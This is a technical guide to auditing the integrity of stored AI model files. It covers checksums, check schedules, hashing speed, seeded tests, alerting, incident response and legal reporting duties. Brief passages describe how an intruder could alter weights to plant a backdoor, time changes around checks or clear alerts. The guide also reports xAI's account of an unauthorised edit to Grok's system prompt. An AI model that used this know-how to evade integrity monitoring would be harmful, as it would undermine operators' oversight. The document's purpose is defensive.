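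S3 accepts files above 5 GB only in parts, which affects most large models. For these uploads it offers SHA-256 only as a composite of the parts' checksums, so uploading a 17 GB weight file from Kimi K3 produces no SHA-256 value that an auditor can compare with the publisher's. The newer S3 checksum job can compute a full-object SHA-256 for the stored file. The auditor should confirm that the job's report gives the type as full object, and should not accept the file's ETag, another S3 identifier, as a substitute. APTrust, a digital preservation consortium, points out that the ETag of a file uploaded in parts depends on the upload process as well as the data.

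AWS's *Compute checksums* describes some practical limits. A report can take a few hours, or up to a week for two of the archive classes. The job can't process files encrypted with keys that the customer supplies. Unless the list of files specifies versions, S3 hashes only the latest version of each. This works for a model in service, because a server that requests a file by name also gets the latest version. To verify a particular protected copy, the list has to specify its version, because S3's write-once feature preserves the old version but still lets people upload a new one under the same name.

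The job gives good protection against an intruder in the customer's own account, who can replace a model but can't alter how S3 computes the hash. The intruder could still remove a file from the list or edit the finished report, so the customer should keep both in a separate account. The job gives much weaker protection against a compromised or dishonest provider, so the customer should also occasionally download a few random files and hash them on its own machine.

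DuraCloud uses the same job to compare two copies of each file in S3. This is a sensible way to find decay because two copies are very unlikely to decay identically. It would not reveal tampering, because S3 typically copies a new upload to the second location within 15 minutes, after which the copies match again. DuraCloud acknowledges that its method depends on the claims of one provider. For stricter requirements, it advises computing checksums before the upload and keeping them outside S3, as is already done for a well-protected baseline.

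### How often to check

Suppose checks run every *T* days and an intruder alters a file at a random moment between two checks. The delay until the next check is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*, so it averages *T*/2. If the intruder restores the original file after *d* days, where *d* is less than *T*, the chance that a check runs before then is *d*/*T*.

| Interval | Average delay | Longest delay | Chance of detecting a two-day change |
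|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 182 days | 365 days | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 7% |
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 29% |
| One day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% |

The standards set only a minimum frequency, so an organisation can check more often. By this calculation, moving from yearly to weekly checks cuts the average detection delay by about 179 days. Moving from weekly to daily checks cuts it by only another three days, but greatly improves the chance of catching a brief change.

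Missing a check doubles the time between checks. In the quarter when the toy model's owner missed one weekly check, a change made during the resulting two-week gap would have gone unnoticed for seven days on average.

An intruder who knows the schedule will time the change to suit it. Altering the file just after a check gives them nearly the whole interval to use it, and they can restore it before the next check. Running each week's check at a random time makes this harder, but two successive checks could then be almost fourteen days apart, and the average delay rises to 7/12 of a week, or about 4.1 days. A better solution is to keep the fixed weekly check and add some unannounced ones. Write alerts also help, because they don't depend on the schedule.

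### How long hashing takes

*Modelstamp* measures SHA-256 at 307 to 312 MiB a second, or 3.3 seconds for a 1 GiB file. At 310 MiB a second, an 810 GB model would take about 42 minutes. This estimate is extrapolated from files of at most 1 GiB, which the operating system had already read into memory. A slow disk or network would make the real check longer, while a processor with SHA-256 instructions might finish much sooner.

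A weekly 42-minute check is easy to schedule for one model, but a large collection needs more planning. The Intel paper estimates that hashing 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB each, one after another on conventional processors, would take 50 to 100 hours, which assumes a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second. At Modelstamp's speed, the same collection would take almost 18 days, so a weekly check would need at least three programs running in parallel.

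The simplest way to speed up the check is to hash several files at once. Each file keeps its ordinary SHA-256 value, so the baseline doesn't change. Eight programs running at Modelstamp's speed could hash the 810 GB in just over five minutes, if the storage could deliver 2.6 GB a second. Over a network link of 10 gigabits a second, the transfer alone takes almost eleven minutes, however many processors are used.

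GPUs can hash much faster still. In Gan and Ghodsi's design, each of many GPU threads hashes one block of 8,192 bytes, and the GPU then combines the results in pairs until one value remains. They tried three ways of arranging the work:

- Copying all the weights into one continuous area first is simple but doubles the memory needed.
- Hashing each layer separately is usually slowest, but shows which layer has changed.
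- Hashing the weights where they already are was usually fastest, and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for a model of 8.6 GB.

With SHA-256, these methods ran 1.1 to 30 times as fast as the conventional baseline on the main test GPU, and up to 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. They ran up to 269 times as fast with SHA-3, which lacks the special processor instructions that speed up SHA-256. Gan and Ghodsi also tried lattice hashing, which adds the block hashes together instead of combining them in a tree. This ran up to 500 times as fast on a GPU as on a conventional processor. Four types of GPU gave identical hashes, so hashes recorded on one type can be checked on the others. The largest model they tested was 8.6 GB, about a hundredth of 810 GB.

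The Intel paper describes a method for hashing models too large for one GPU's memory. The method loads one section at a time, hashes it, frees the memory, and finally combines the section hashes in a tree. According to the paper, the time for a 100 GB model should fall from minutes to seconds, which is plausible. The paper also gives a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but that can apply only to data already in the GPU, because moving one gigabyte there from main memory takes about 31 milliseconds at the paper's own figure of 32 GB a second.

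GPU hashing is most useful at load, when the weights have to be copied to the GPU anyway. It makes a check at every start fast enough that a team has little reason to skip it. It helps less with a weekly check of stored files, because reading the files is often the slowest part and the GPUs are usually busy. Reusing earlier results also saves time, but the Intel paper notes that a cached result can become out of date if someone changes the model afterwards.

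### Seeded tests

A seeded test, which uses a deliberate and harmless change to see whether the monitoring reports it, might run as follows:

1. **Approval.** Someone with authority over the storage approves the test in writing. The approval names the file, the original and altered hashes, the time, and a person who can stop the test. The staff who normally receive alerts don't know about it.
2. **Preparation.** The organisation creates a small dummy model, registers it and adds it to the monitoring job like any other model. No production server has permission to load it. The auditor waits until it has passed at least one ordinary check.
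3. **The change.** An engineer saves a copy of the file, changes one byte without altering the file's size, and resets the modification date. The auditor notes the exact time.
4. **Waiting.** Nobody starts the job by hand. The auditor records when the check fails and when somebody responds.
5. **Clean-up.** The engineer restores the file, and the auditor confirms its hash. The organisation removes any temporary permissions, tells the staff, and marks the incident as a test. At the next scheduled check, the file should pass against the original baseline.

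If the restored file fails the last check, somebody may have cleared the alert by recording the altered file's hash as the new baseline. The same person might do that after a real attack.

Using a dummy model for the test avoids harm to customers. Altering a byte in a live model could change its answers, or could stop a server that rejects altered files from working. The approval specifies the file to be changed and the hash that will result, so an intruder can't pass off a different change as part of the test. Staff can treat a change to any other file, or one that produces any other hash, as a real incident.

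Changing a single byte tests only one kind of tampering, so the auditor can add other tests. Deleting a listed file should cause a failed check. Adding an unlisted file may not, if the job only checks files in the manifest. Changing a file and restoring it an hour later should trigger a write alert, but a weekly check will normally miss it. Restoring an older approved version tests whether the job checks for the version that should be in service. The auditor should write down the expected result of each test beforehand, so that nobody can explain away an unexpected one.

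If the monitoring misses a change that it should have caught, the auditor can report a finding from that one test. A detected change shows only that the monitoring worked for that kind of change, on that file, at that time. If the auditor makes the same test change in ten randomly chosen model folders and the monitoring detects all ten, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it detects more than 74% of such changes, since 0.74^10 is about 5%. Random choice is important because a test on a dummy model that the monitoring team set up with special care is weak evidence about folders that nobody has looked at for a year.

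## Alerts: who is told, how fast, and how many are false

A failed check first produces a log entry, which records the event but which nobody has to read. An alert is a message that a system sends to a particular person when an event meets a rule, and that person is expected to respond. An incident is an event that somebody has judged serious enough to handle under the organisation's incident plan. In the toy model, each weekly check writes three log entries, one per file. The mismatch in config.json should also trigger an alert, and the mismatch becomes an incident if nobody can show that the change was approved.

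### From a failed check to a named person

Suppose the owner checks the toy model at 2 a.m. on Monday, 30 November. The news might travel like this:

1. **Event record, 02:00.** The monitoring job records the failed check, with the time, the file and both hashes.
2. **Central log system, 02:01.** The job sends the record to a system that collects logs from all the company's machines. An intruder who controls only the model server can't delete it there.
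3. **Rule, 02:02.** The log system compares each new record with a list of rules. One of them turns every failed integrity check into an alert.
4. **Notification, 02:02.** A paging service calls the engineer on duty, who is asleep and doesn't answer.
5. **Escalation, 02:17.** After fifteen minutes without a reply, the service calls a second engineer.
6. **Acknowledgement, 02:24.** The second engineer confirms, under their own name, that they are looking into it.

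This took 24 minutes, and the owner's policy allows an hour. Any step can fail while the others work. After a software update, the job may write "mismatch" while the alert rule still looks for "failed". The phone number may belong to someone who has left. A message to a shared mailbox may go unanswered because each reader assumes a colleague has dealt with it, so one named person should acknowledge it.

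An engineer who altered a model could also be on duty when the alert arrives, and could close it. The organisation can guard against this by copying every alert to someone who has no write access to the models.

The job should report each failure as soon as it finds it. Some jobs send a single summary at the end of the run, which is harmless for three tiny files. But the weekly run for the provider with a petabyte of models takes nearly six days, so a summary could delay news of the first mismatch by most of a week.

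With weekly checks, an altered file goes unnoticed for 3.5 days on average, so cutting the notification time from an hour to ten minutes saves little time. Avoiding a wait from Friday evening to Monday morning saves much more. Alerts about writes to model files reach the log system within minutes, so most of the delay with them comes from the human response.

The Cloud Security Alliance's general control on alerting, LOG-03, requires organisations to monitor security-related events and alert the people responsible. The auditor asks how the provider defines these events, sets alert thresholds and chooses recipients, and whether it reviews the settings from time to time. It makes sense to allow several failed logins before sending an alert, since people mistype passwords, but a single failed integrity check should trigger one.

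LOG-03 also fills a gap in the model provider's audit steps for MDS-08, which don't mention alerting. For LOG-03, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives tampering with a model's integrity as an example of an incident that needs an alert, and requires defined roles for triage and escalation. An auditor can therefore cite LOG-03 against a model provider that logs failed checks but tells nobody. Neither control sets a deadline for alerts, so the organisation's own policy or a contract has to set one. NIST's SI-7(2) also requires notification, but only for high-impact systems.

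### What the alert should contain

An engineer woken at 2 a.m. by a message that reads "integrity check failed" has to start by finding out which file, which copy and which version. A usable alert for the toy model would contain the following:

| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| File and location | config.json, main production store | Other copies may be intact |
| Expected and computed hash | 5feceb66, 6b86b273 | The engineer can look for the new hash in change records and old baselines |
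| Baseline version | Version 4, approved 2 November | An outdated baseline may explain the mismatch |
| Last good check | 23 November, 02:00 | The change happened after this time |
| Recent writers | Account deploy-2, 29 November, 03:12 | Somebody can ask the account's owner |
| Systems serving the model | Server A, loaded 20 November; server B, loaded 29 November, 04:00 | Shows who may be using the altered file |

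The last two rows of this invented example are the most useful. Server A loaded the model before the write, so it still has the approved setting in memory. Server B loaded it 48 minutes after the write and is probably using the altered setting. A real alert should give all 64 digits of each hash, in case the engineer needs to search for it.

The monitoring job already has the first four items. The log system has to get the writers from the storage system's access log and the servers from whatever software starts them. This works only if the records use the same names for models and files. Under LOG-09, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that log records include identifiers for linking events across systems. If a lookup fails, the alert should still go out, with the item marked as missing.

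### When no alert arrives

A week without alerts could mean that every file matched or that the monitoring stopped. The recipient can't tell which.

In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted about 300 GB from the main database while trying to repair a standby one. The company then looked for its daily backups and found an empty storage folder. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (GitLab, 2017) attributes the missing backups to an outdated version of the database software, which made the backup job stop with an error each time. The job emailed failure notices, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they failed an authentication check, so nobody at the company knew about the problem. The company also had no one responsible for testing the backups. GitLab restored its service from a copy that an engineer happened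 to have made six hours before the accident, but lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

A backup is a different job from an integrity check, but the failure would look the same in both. The toy model's missed check could have been even harder to notice, because a job that stops when the disk is full may be unable to log its own failure.

The usual remedy is to have the job send a message when it finishes successfully, and have a separate system raise an alert if that message hasn't arrived by a deadline. If a check starts at 2 a.m. and normally takes 42 minutes, the deadline might be 4 a.m. With this alert, the toy model's owner would have learned of the full disk the same night and could have rerun the check that day, avoiding the two-week gap.

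A job's completion message should give the number of files expected, read and matched. Otherwise, a job that read only one file of three and found it intact could report success. The list of expected models should come from the registry or the storage listing. If it comes from the job's own settings, a model that somebody forgot to add will never be flagged as overdue.

The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps for LOG-14, the control on failures of the monitoring itself, include checking that there is a fallback if the main logging system fails and that an unacknowledged notice goes automatically to someone else. GitLab's email notices had neither safeguard.

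The company with 228 monitored models will send about 119 missed-check alerts a year if 1% of its weekly checks run late. It can reduce that number by having the job retry once before the deadline and by sending one alert per failed run, with a list of the affected models.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

When a check fails, the hashes really do differ, but the alert is a false alarm if the cause turns out to be harmless. Suppose that in one year a company has *a* approved updates that nobody added to the baseline, *c* corrupted files and *u* unauthorised changes, each producing one alert. The chance that a given alert is about an unauthorised change is then *u*/(*a* + *c* + *u*).

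The numbers below are invented but plausible for a company with a few hundred models. Each year, the company has 40 approved updates missing from the baseline and four corruptions. It also has one unauthorised change every ten years (0.1 a year).

| Alerts sent for | Approved updates | Corruptions | Unauthorised changes | Alerts a year | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mismatch | 40 | 4 | 0.1 | 44.1 | 0.2% |
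| Mismatches without a change record | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 1.6% |
| The same, with corruption ruled out | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.8% |

In the second row, the log system checks for a change record before alerting anyone, and finds one for 38 of the 40 updates. Staff now receive an alert about every two months instead of almost every week. They deal with 60 harmless alerts between real attacks, down from 440.

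The match must be strict, meaning that the change record names the file and its exact new hash, and that someone approved it before the write. A looser rule, such as ignoring any mismatch during planned maintenance, would produce similar figures but could hide an attack. If a quarter of unauthorised changes happened during maintenance, nobody would be alerted to them, but the share in the second row would fall only from 1.6% to 1.2%.

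After an alert is matched, somebody still has to approve a new baseline, because the file will fail again every week until they do. If the 40 updates came at a steady pace and nobody corrected the baseline, the job would report over 1,000 failures in the first year. The system should keep one alert open for each mismatch and add later failures to it.

### How often stored files go bad

The figure of four corruptions can be compared with field data. In the largest study of disks, which is old but detailed, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues followed 1.53 million disks in customers' storage systems for 41 months (*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, 2008). The systems kept a checksum with every 4 kB block and checked it at each read. These checks found about 400,000 mismatches on 3,855 disks, or one disk in 400. On average, 0.466% of the cheaper "nearline" disks developed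 a mismatch each year, against 0.042% of the enterprise disks.

If each of the company's 263 model directories holds 810 GB, the total is 213 TB, which would fit on eleven 20 TB nearline disks. At the study's rate, one of these disks would develop a mismatch about every twenty years. But the disks in the study were much smaller. If the risk depends on the amount of data instead of the number of disks, the estimate should be based on the 427 disks of 500 GB that the company would have needed at the time, and two of those would be affected each year. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found no clear effect of disk size, which favours the lower estimate, although they could test only the sizes then in use.

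Many of these errors would never reach an integrity check, because the storage systems in the study regularly read every block to look for damage and could usually rebuild a bad block from redundant data on other disks. An organisation with similar storage should see few failed checks from disk decay, so four a year is probably too high an estimate for decay alone.

Other causes push the figure up. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a secondary source, describes a 2007 CERN test that found 500 errors in about 97 petabytes of written data, or one for every 194 TB. At that rate, copying the company's whole collection once would produce about one error. In a survey of 89 archives and similar organisations, NDSA (2026), a digital preservation alliance, found that checksum errors were infrequent and that a quarter of respondents had never seen one. The most common causes were corrupted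 data and interrupted network transfers.

Corruption also comes in clusters. Half of the affected disks in the 2008 study had three mismatches or fewer, but the worst 1% produced more than half of all mismatches. One storage system had 92 affected disks, probably because of a faulty shared component such as a controller. An alert system should group failures from the same disk or controller so that one broken part doesn't trigger hundreds of messages. A person should still review the full list of failures, because an intruder's change could be among the damaged files.

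An intact file can fail a check because the machine that hashed it made a mistake. Google's database Spanner, which holds several exabytes, detects or prevents corruption from faulty hardware several times a week (Bacon, 2022, *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System*). The fault is usually in a single processor core, and a checksum mismatch is one of the best signs of a bad machine. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing for processors already known to be defective, or about one every 51 days. If hashing triggered errors at the same rate, a defective machine that hashed files around the clock would raise about seven false alarms a year. Few machines are defective, perhaps one in a thousand at Meta, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO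 Category Mistake*.

Hashing the failed file again on a second machine would catch most of these mistakes, and takes about a minute for a 17 GB file. If the second hash matches the baseline, the first machine is suspect. The engineer should also check the access log for a write between the two readings, because an intruder might have restored the file.

In the first row of the table, eliminating corruption would raise the share of alerts caused by unauthorised changes only from 0.23% to 0.25%, because the 40 approved updates cause nearly all the alerts. A company with too many false alarms should therefore fix its change records before it buys better disks.

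### Will staff ignore the alerts?

People who receive hundreds of harmless alerts learn to expect the next one to be harmless too. A critic could argue that alerts about model files will go unread, like many other security alerts, and that even the improved figure of 1.6% is too low to keep people paying attention.

Experience at Google gives this objection some support. Bacon reports that an engineer who has spent hours or days investigating a corruption and then blamed a transient hardware fault is less likely to pursue the next one as hard. Software bugs in Spanner have reached production because engineers mistook a rare failure for a hardware error. The same could happen with a model if staff who have seen a few corrupted files blame the disk for the next mismatch.

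Released model files should rarely change, whereas logins fail all day for innocent reasons. If engineers save every update as a new version in a new folder and never overwrite an old one, their updates cause no mismatches. The 40 approved updates in the example caused alerts because of poor working habits, which the company can correct. Even before it does, handling 44 alerts a year at an hour each would take only about one working week.

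Alerts on failed checks are less useful for research folders, where training jobs overwrite their checkpoints every few hours, because the failures would be constant and mostly meaningless. It is better to rely on access controls and logs of file writes during a training run, and to record a baseline when the run ends.

Security teams already get reliable alerts from files that nobody should touch. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes decoy models with hidden code that contacts a monitoring service when someone loads them. Legitimate users have no reason to load a decoy, so a well-placed one produces few false alarms. These decoys are meant to catch thieves, but the dummy model from the seeded test can help detect tampering in a similar way. Almost any write to it outside an approved test justifies calling someone immediately, even at night.

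On balance, the objection is a reason to reduce false alarms rather than to do without alerts. The organisation can also require staff to record the cause of every alert before closing it. A run of alerts closed as "probably an update" will show that people have stopped investigating them, and after a year the organisation will have its own figures to replace the invented ones.

### Auditing the alerts

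The auditor first confirms that the live system has an alert rule for failed checks and another for missed checks, and that both cover every monitored model. The auditor then compares the alert recipients with the current staff list and duty rota, and asks whether any recipient could have altered the files.

Next, the auditor traces past failures, starting from the monitoring job's records. If the job recorded fourteen failed checks in a year and the alert system has only twelve alerts, two failures reached nobody. An auditor who started from the alerts would have missed them. For each alert, the auditor looks for an acknowledgement by a named person. An acknowledgement from an automated account doesn't count, and twenty acknowledgements within the same second suggest that somebody cleared the list without reading it.

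Response times should run from the failed comparison to the acknowledgement, so that they include any delay before the notification. This requires the machines' clocks to agree, and LOG-06 requires a reliable time source. Suppose the twelve alerts took 6, 9, 11, 14, 18, 22, 25, 31, 40, 52, 190 and 3,900 minutes. The company met its one-hour policy for ten of the twelve, which can't be worked out from the median of about 24 minutes or the mean of six hours. The longest delay, 65 hours, ran from Friday at 4 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m., which suggests that nobody was on duty at the weekend. The auditor would report both late responses and the two failures that produced no alert.

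The auditor also looks for rules that somebody has switched off. Engineers often mute alerts during maintenance and forget to turn them back on. The rules' change history shows who muted what, when and for how long. The auditor should also check exclusion lists and mail filters that hide alerts. Even an approved exclusion for a single folder that triggers many alerts should be counted as a reduction in monitoring coverage.

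A company with no failed checks all year has no alerts to trace, so the seeded test becomes the main evidence. It gives one complete timing, from the altered byte to the acknowledgement. To see whether anyone hears about a missed check, the auditor can ask for a second test in which an engineer, with approval, stops the job from checking the dummy model. Holding one of the tests at a weekend would show whether somebody is on duty then.

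## Responding to a failed check

Anyone who acknowledges a failed check has to get an approved model back into service and find out what happened to the altered one. Copying the approved file over the altered one restores the model in seconds, but can make the investigation impossible. Organisations should therefore decide in advance the order of the steps and who may make each decision.

In NIST's current guidance on incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) give recommendations rather than a sequence of steps. They explain that detailed procedures vary too much and change too often for one publication to keep up. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is more specific to AI. It includes six sample playbooks,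 which are step-by-step plans for particular kinds of incident such as poisoned training data. None covers an altered file in storage, so an organisation has to write that playbook itself.

In the AI Controls Matrix, control SEF-03 requires an approved response plan, and SEF-07 requires a timely response that fits the severity of the incident. The MDS-08 audit steps for model providers do not cover the response to a mismatch, but an auditor can cite SEF-03 and SEF-07 against a provider. Neither control sets a deadline in hours, so the auditor checks that the organisation has set its own.

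### Nine steps, each with a decision

1. Repeat the check from a second machine that reads the file directly from storage. If the file now passes, investigate the first machine and the access log. If it fails again, continue.
2. Search the change records for the new hash. If someone approved this exact file before the write, the organisation needs a new baseline and the response ends here. Otherwise, treat the change as a suspected incident.
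3. Stop new loads of the model, and decide whether servers that are already running it may carry on.
4. Preserve the altered file, the logs and the access records. Nobody restores anything until someone has confirmed that the copies are complete.
5. Find out which systems loaded the altered file, and when. Decide which of them to isolate.
6. Restore the model from a copy that matches the baseline. Decide whether to replace one file or the whole set.
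7. Verify the restored files before any server loads them. If one fails, go back to step 4.
8. Find the cause, and decide whether the way in is now closed.
9. Review what the altered model produced while it was in service, and decide whom to tell.

The first two steps usually take minutes, because only the failed file needs a second hash. If they are likely to take longer, the engineer should block new loads straight away and lift the block if the change turns out to be legitimate.

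Someone must have the authority to impose the block. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, AI engineers carry it out, the legal team is consulted and the communications team is informed. Waiting to consult the legal team overnight could leave an altered model in service for hours. It makes sense to let the engineer on duty block new loads without approval, because that is easy to reverse, and to reserve a full shutdown for the commander.

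SEF-06 requires a defined process for triage, which means judging how serious an event is and how quickly to deal with it. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggest weighing factors such as the system's importance and how easily it can recover. A mismatch in a live model should be handled before one in a retired copy, unless the same account wrote to both.

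To find the affected systems, the engineer needs records of which server loaded which files. Under LOG-09, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that model providers' logs capture model loading and version switching. If those records are missing, it is safest to assume that every server started since the last good check has the altered file. The engineer should also search all other storage for the altered file's hash and for other writes by the same account. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an incident active on systems nobody examined.

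Steps 6 to 8 overlap in practice. Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root causes before restored systems return to production, but they note that recovery from an incident now often takes weeks or months. Few companies could keep a model out of service that long. If the company knows how the file was altered, a reasonable compromise is to close that route at once, for instance by revoking the account's access, then restore the model and watch it closely while the investigation continues. If it doesn't know, the restored copy should go to a new location with new credentials.

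The review of outputs depends on logs too. Under LOG-16, auditors check that output records include the model version, the time and a request number. An altered file usually keeps the old version label, so reviewers have to select the suspect answers by server and load time. The Coalition for Secure AI stresses keeping the raw outputs, since a model generally won't give exactly the same answer twice. Reviewers can put a sample of the logged questions to the approved model several times and look for logged answers outside its normal range. A sample may miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger, so they should also search the logged questions for odd recurring phrases. If the model gave medical advice, someone qualified should read all of it.

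### Why the altered file must survive

A hash can't be turned back into the file that produced it, so once somebody overwrites the altered file, the log shows that it differed but not how. An engineer who has both the altered file and the original can compare them byte by byte. A single flipped bit in a 17 GB weight file suggests a hardware fault, while thousands of changed values confined to one layer suggest a deliberate edit.

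Overwriting the file also replaces its modification time and owner, and adds a write by the engineer's account to the log. In cloud storage, the old version survives an overwrite only if the customer has turned on versioning, and an automatic clean-up rule may still delete it a month later. Restarting a server erases the copy of the model in its memory, which may be the only evidence of what the server was running.

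The Coalition for Secure AI lists making forensic copies and copying the model weights as steps before containment. Following that order strictly would let more servers load the altered model during the copying. Blocking new loads doesn't change the file, so it can safely come first. But isolating or restarting a server should wait until its memory has been copied, unless the server is doing harm.

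Preserving the evidence takes little storage. If one of Kimi K3's weight files fails the check and the rest match, the organisation needs to keep 17 GB instead of 1.56 TB. It should store a copy of the failed file where the suspected accounts can't write, record its hash, and make sure no server can load it. It should also suspend the automatic deletion of relevant logs.

Nelson and colleagues accept that many incidents don't need a formal chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and when. They advise considering the chance of prosecution and the cost of keeping the data. A damaged disk hardly justifies the paperwork, but an unexplained write by an employee's account does, as the criminal conviction in Beijing suggests.

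### Failing closed or staying in service

A system fails closed if it refuses to load or serve a model whose integrity check has failed or could not finish. It fails open if it records the problem and uses the model anyway.

The case for failing closed is that nobody can tell in the first few minutes what an altered model will do. It may pass every casual test and still contain a backdoor. If the change lets hidden code run, the damage may be done as soon as a server loads the files. A rule without exceptions also protects the engineer on duty from pressure by a manager who wants the service back.

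The case for keeping a model in service after a failed check is strongest where people depend on it. If a hospital stops using a model that flags urgent scans, urgent cases wait in the ordinary queue and some patients will certainly get treatment later, whereas the mismatch is probably an update that nobody recorded. Failing closed also gives an intruder an easy way to cause an outage, because changing one byte is enough. If the baseline store is unreachable, every check is incomplete, so a minor network fault could stop every model that tries to start.

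Refusing to serve a model after a mismatch causes harm *C*, because the model is unavailable until staff have investigated. Continuing to serve it for that time causes harm *H* if the mismatch is an unauthorised change. If the chance of that is *p*, continuing causes *pH* of harm on average, so refusing is better when *H* is more than *C*/*p*. In the invented company with 44.1 alerts a year and one unauthorised change every ten years, *p* is 1 in 441, so refusing at every mismatch makes sense only if a tampered model would do at least 441 times as much harm as an outage. After staff have checked the mismatch against the change records and ruled out corruption, *p* rises to 1 in 21, and the threshold falls to 21 times. The formula understates the case for refusing because it treats corrupted files as harmless, when a damaged model can also give wrong answers.

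The calculation supports checking the change records before shutting anything down. It also supports reducing *C*, and the best way to do that is to revert to the last verified version. If the older model works almost as well, so that switching to it costs a fiftieth as much as an outage, refusing the altered file at any mismatch is worthwhile once *H* is about nine times *C*.

Before a check fails, the organisation needs an older version of the model to fall back on, kept in separate storage, verified against its own baseline and recorded as still fit for use. A version withdrawn because its chat template exposed private instructions would be a poor choice. For an urgent service, a standby server can keep the older version loaded, though this uses extra memory.

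An organisation can also keep part of the service running. Servers that loaded the approved files before the change can continue while the organisation blocks new loads. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests disabling a model's tools, restricting high-risk features or having a person review its output. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure will last, and give the example of an emergency workaround that must end within hours. A hospital could let a named doctor approve two more hours of use while a person checks every scan the model marks as routine. Servers can keep a signed copy of the manifest to check files against when they cannot reach the baseline store.

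For most models, the sensible default is to refuse the altered file and fall back to the last verified version. Exceptions are justified where an outage would hurt people and no fallback exists, but the organisation should approve them in writing before any incident. The auditor can then compare what staff did with what they had agreed to do.

### xAI and the changes to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, someone bypassed the review process for prompts and made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change directed Grok to give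 a specific response on a political topic.

heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the fault and that Grok was answering normally again after a few hours. xAI did not say who had made the change, or how that person had obtained such access without anyone noticing at first. IT-Online lists the measures that xAI announced:

- publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can review each change
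- further checks so that employees can't modify the prompt without review
- a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, for bad answers that automated systems miss

Every hash of Grok's weights could have matched throughout, because a prompt isn't part of the weight files. An organisation can still store its prompt as a file, include it in the manifest and compare the prompt in use with the approved one. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders compare Grok's behaviour with it, but they can't confirm that xAI's servers use the published text.

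Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, before the May change, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Under SEF-09, an organisation must review its incident records for patterns and root causes. Such a review should pick up two unauthorised prompt changes in about three months. The public account doesn't explain the root cause, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks address it.

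### When the law requires a report

Two American states have laws that mention changes to model weights, and both set a high threshold. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

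New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, including the injury requirement, but allows only 72 hours to report. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a slow internal investigation doesn't postpone the deadline. Some older summaries of the law are misleading. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a broader definition that the amendment has since replaced. Under that definition, compromised weights could count without any injury if they showed an increased risk of critical harm.

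The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act adds reporting deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. An intruder who altered a model's weights could therefore trigger a report under the Code even if nobody was hurt.

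| Rule | Altered weights count if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or bodily injury results | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Death or bodily injury results | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk |
| EU Code of Practice | The change amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach, or leads to serious harm | 5 days for a breach, 2 for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

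Almost all failed checks fall below these thresholds, including those caused by corrupted files or unrecorded updates. At least in the two states, deliberate tampering also falls below them if an engineer catches it before anyone is hurt. Both states define weights as numerical parameters adjusted through training, so editing a chat template or configuration file doesn't count as modifying weights, even if the edit causes an injury. It would have to qualify in another way, such as under the separate provisions on catastrophic harm. A company that only runs a model someone else trained is not a frontier developer.

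A failed check can still cause legal trouble for the largest developers even when they don't have to report it. California and New York require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. A developer that promised weekly checks and ignored a mismatch could be in breach even if no injury resulted. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The National Law Review puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation.

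Smaller companies are more likely to owe a report under a contract or a privacy law. Under SEF-08, organisations must report material security breaches, including those in their supply chain, as their agreements and the law require. If an altered model exposed personal data, European data protection law generally allows 72 hours to notify the regulator.

### One night with the toy model

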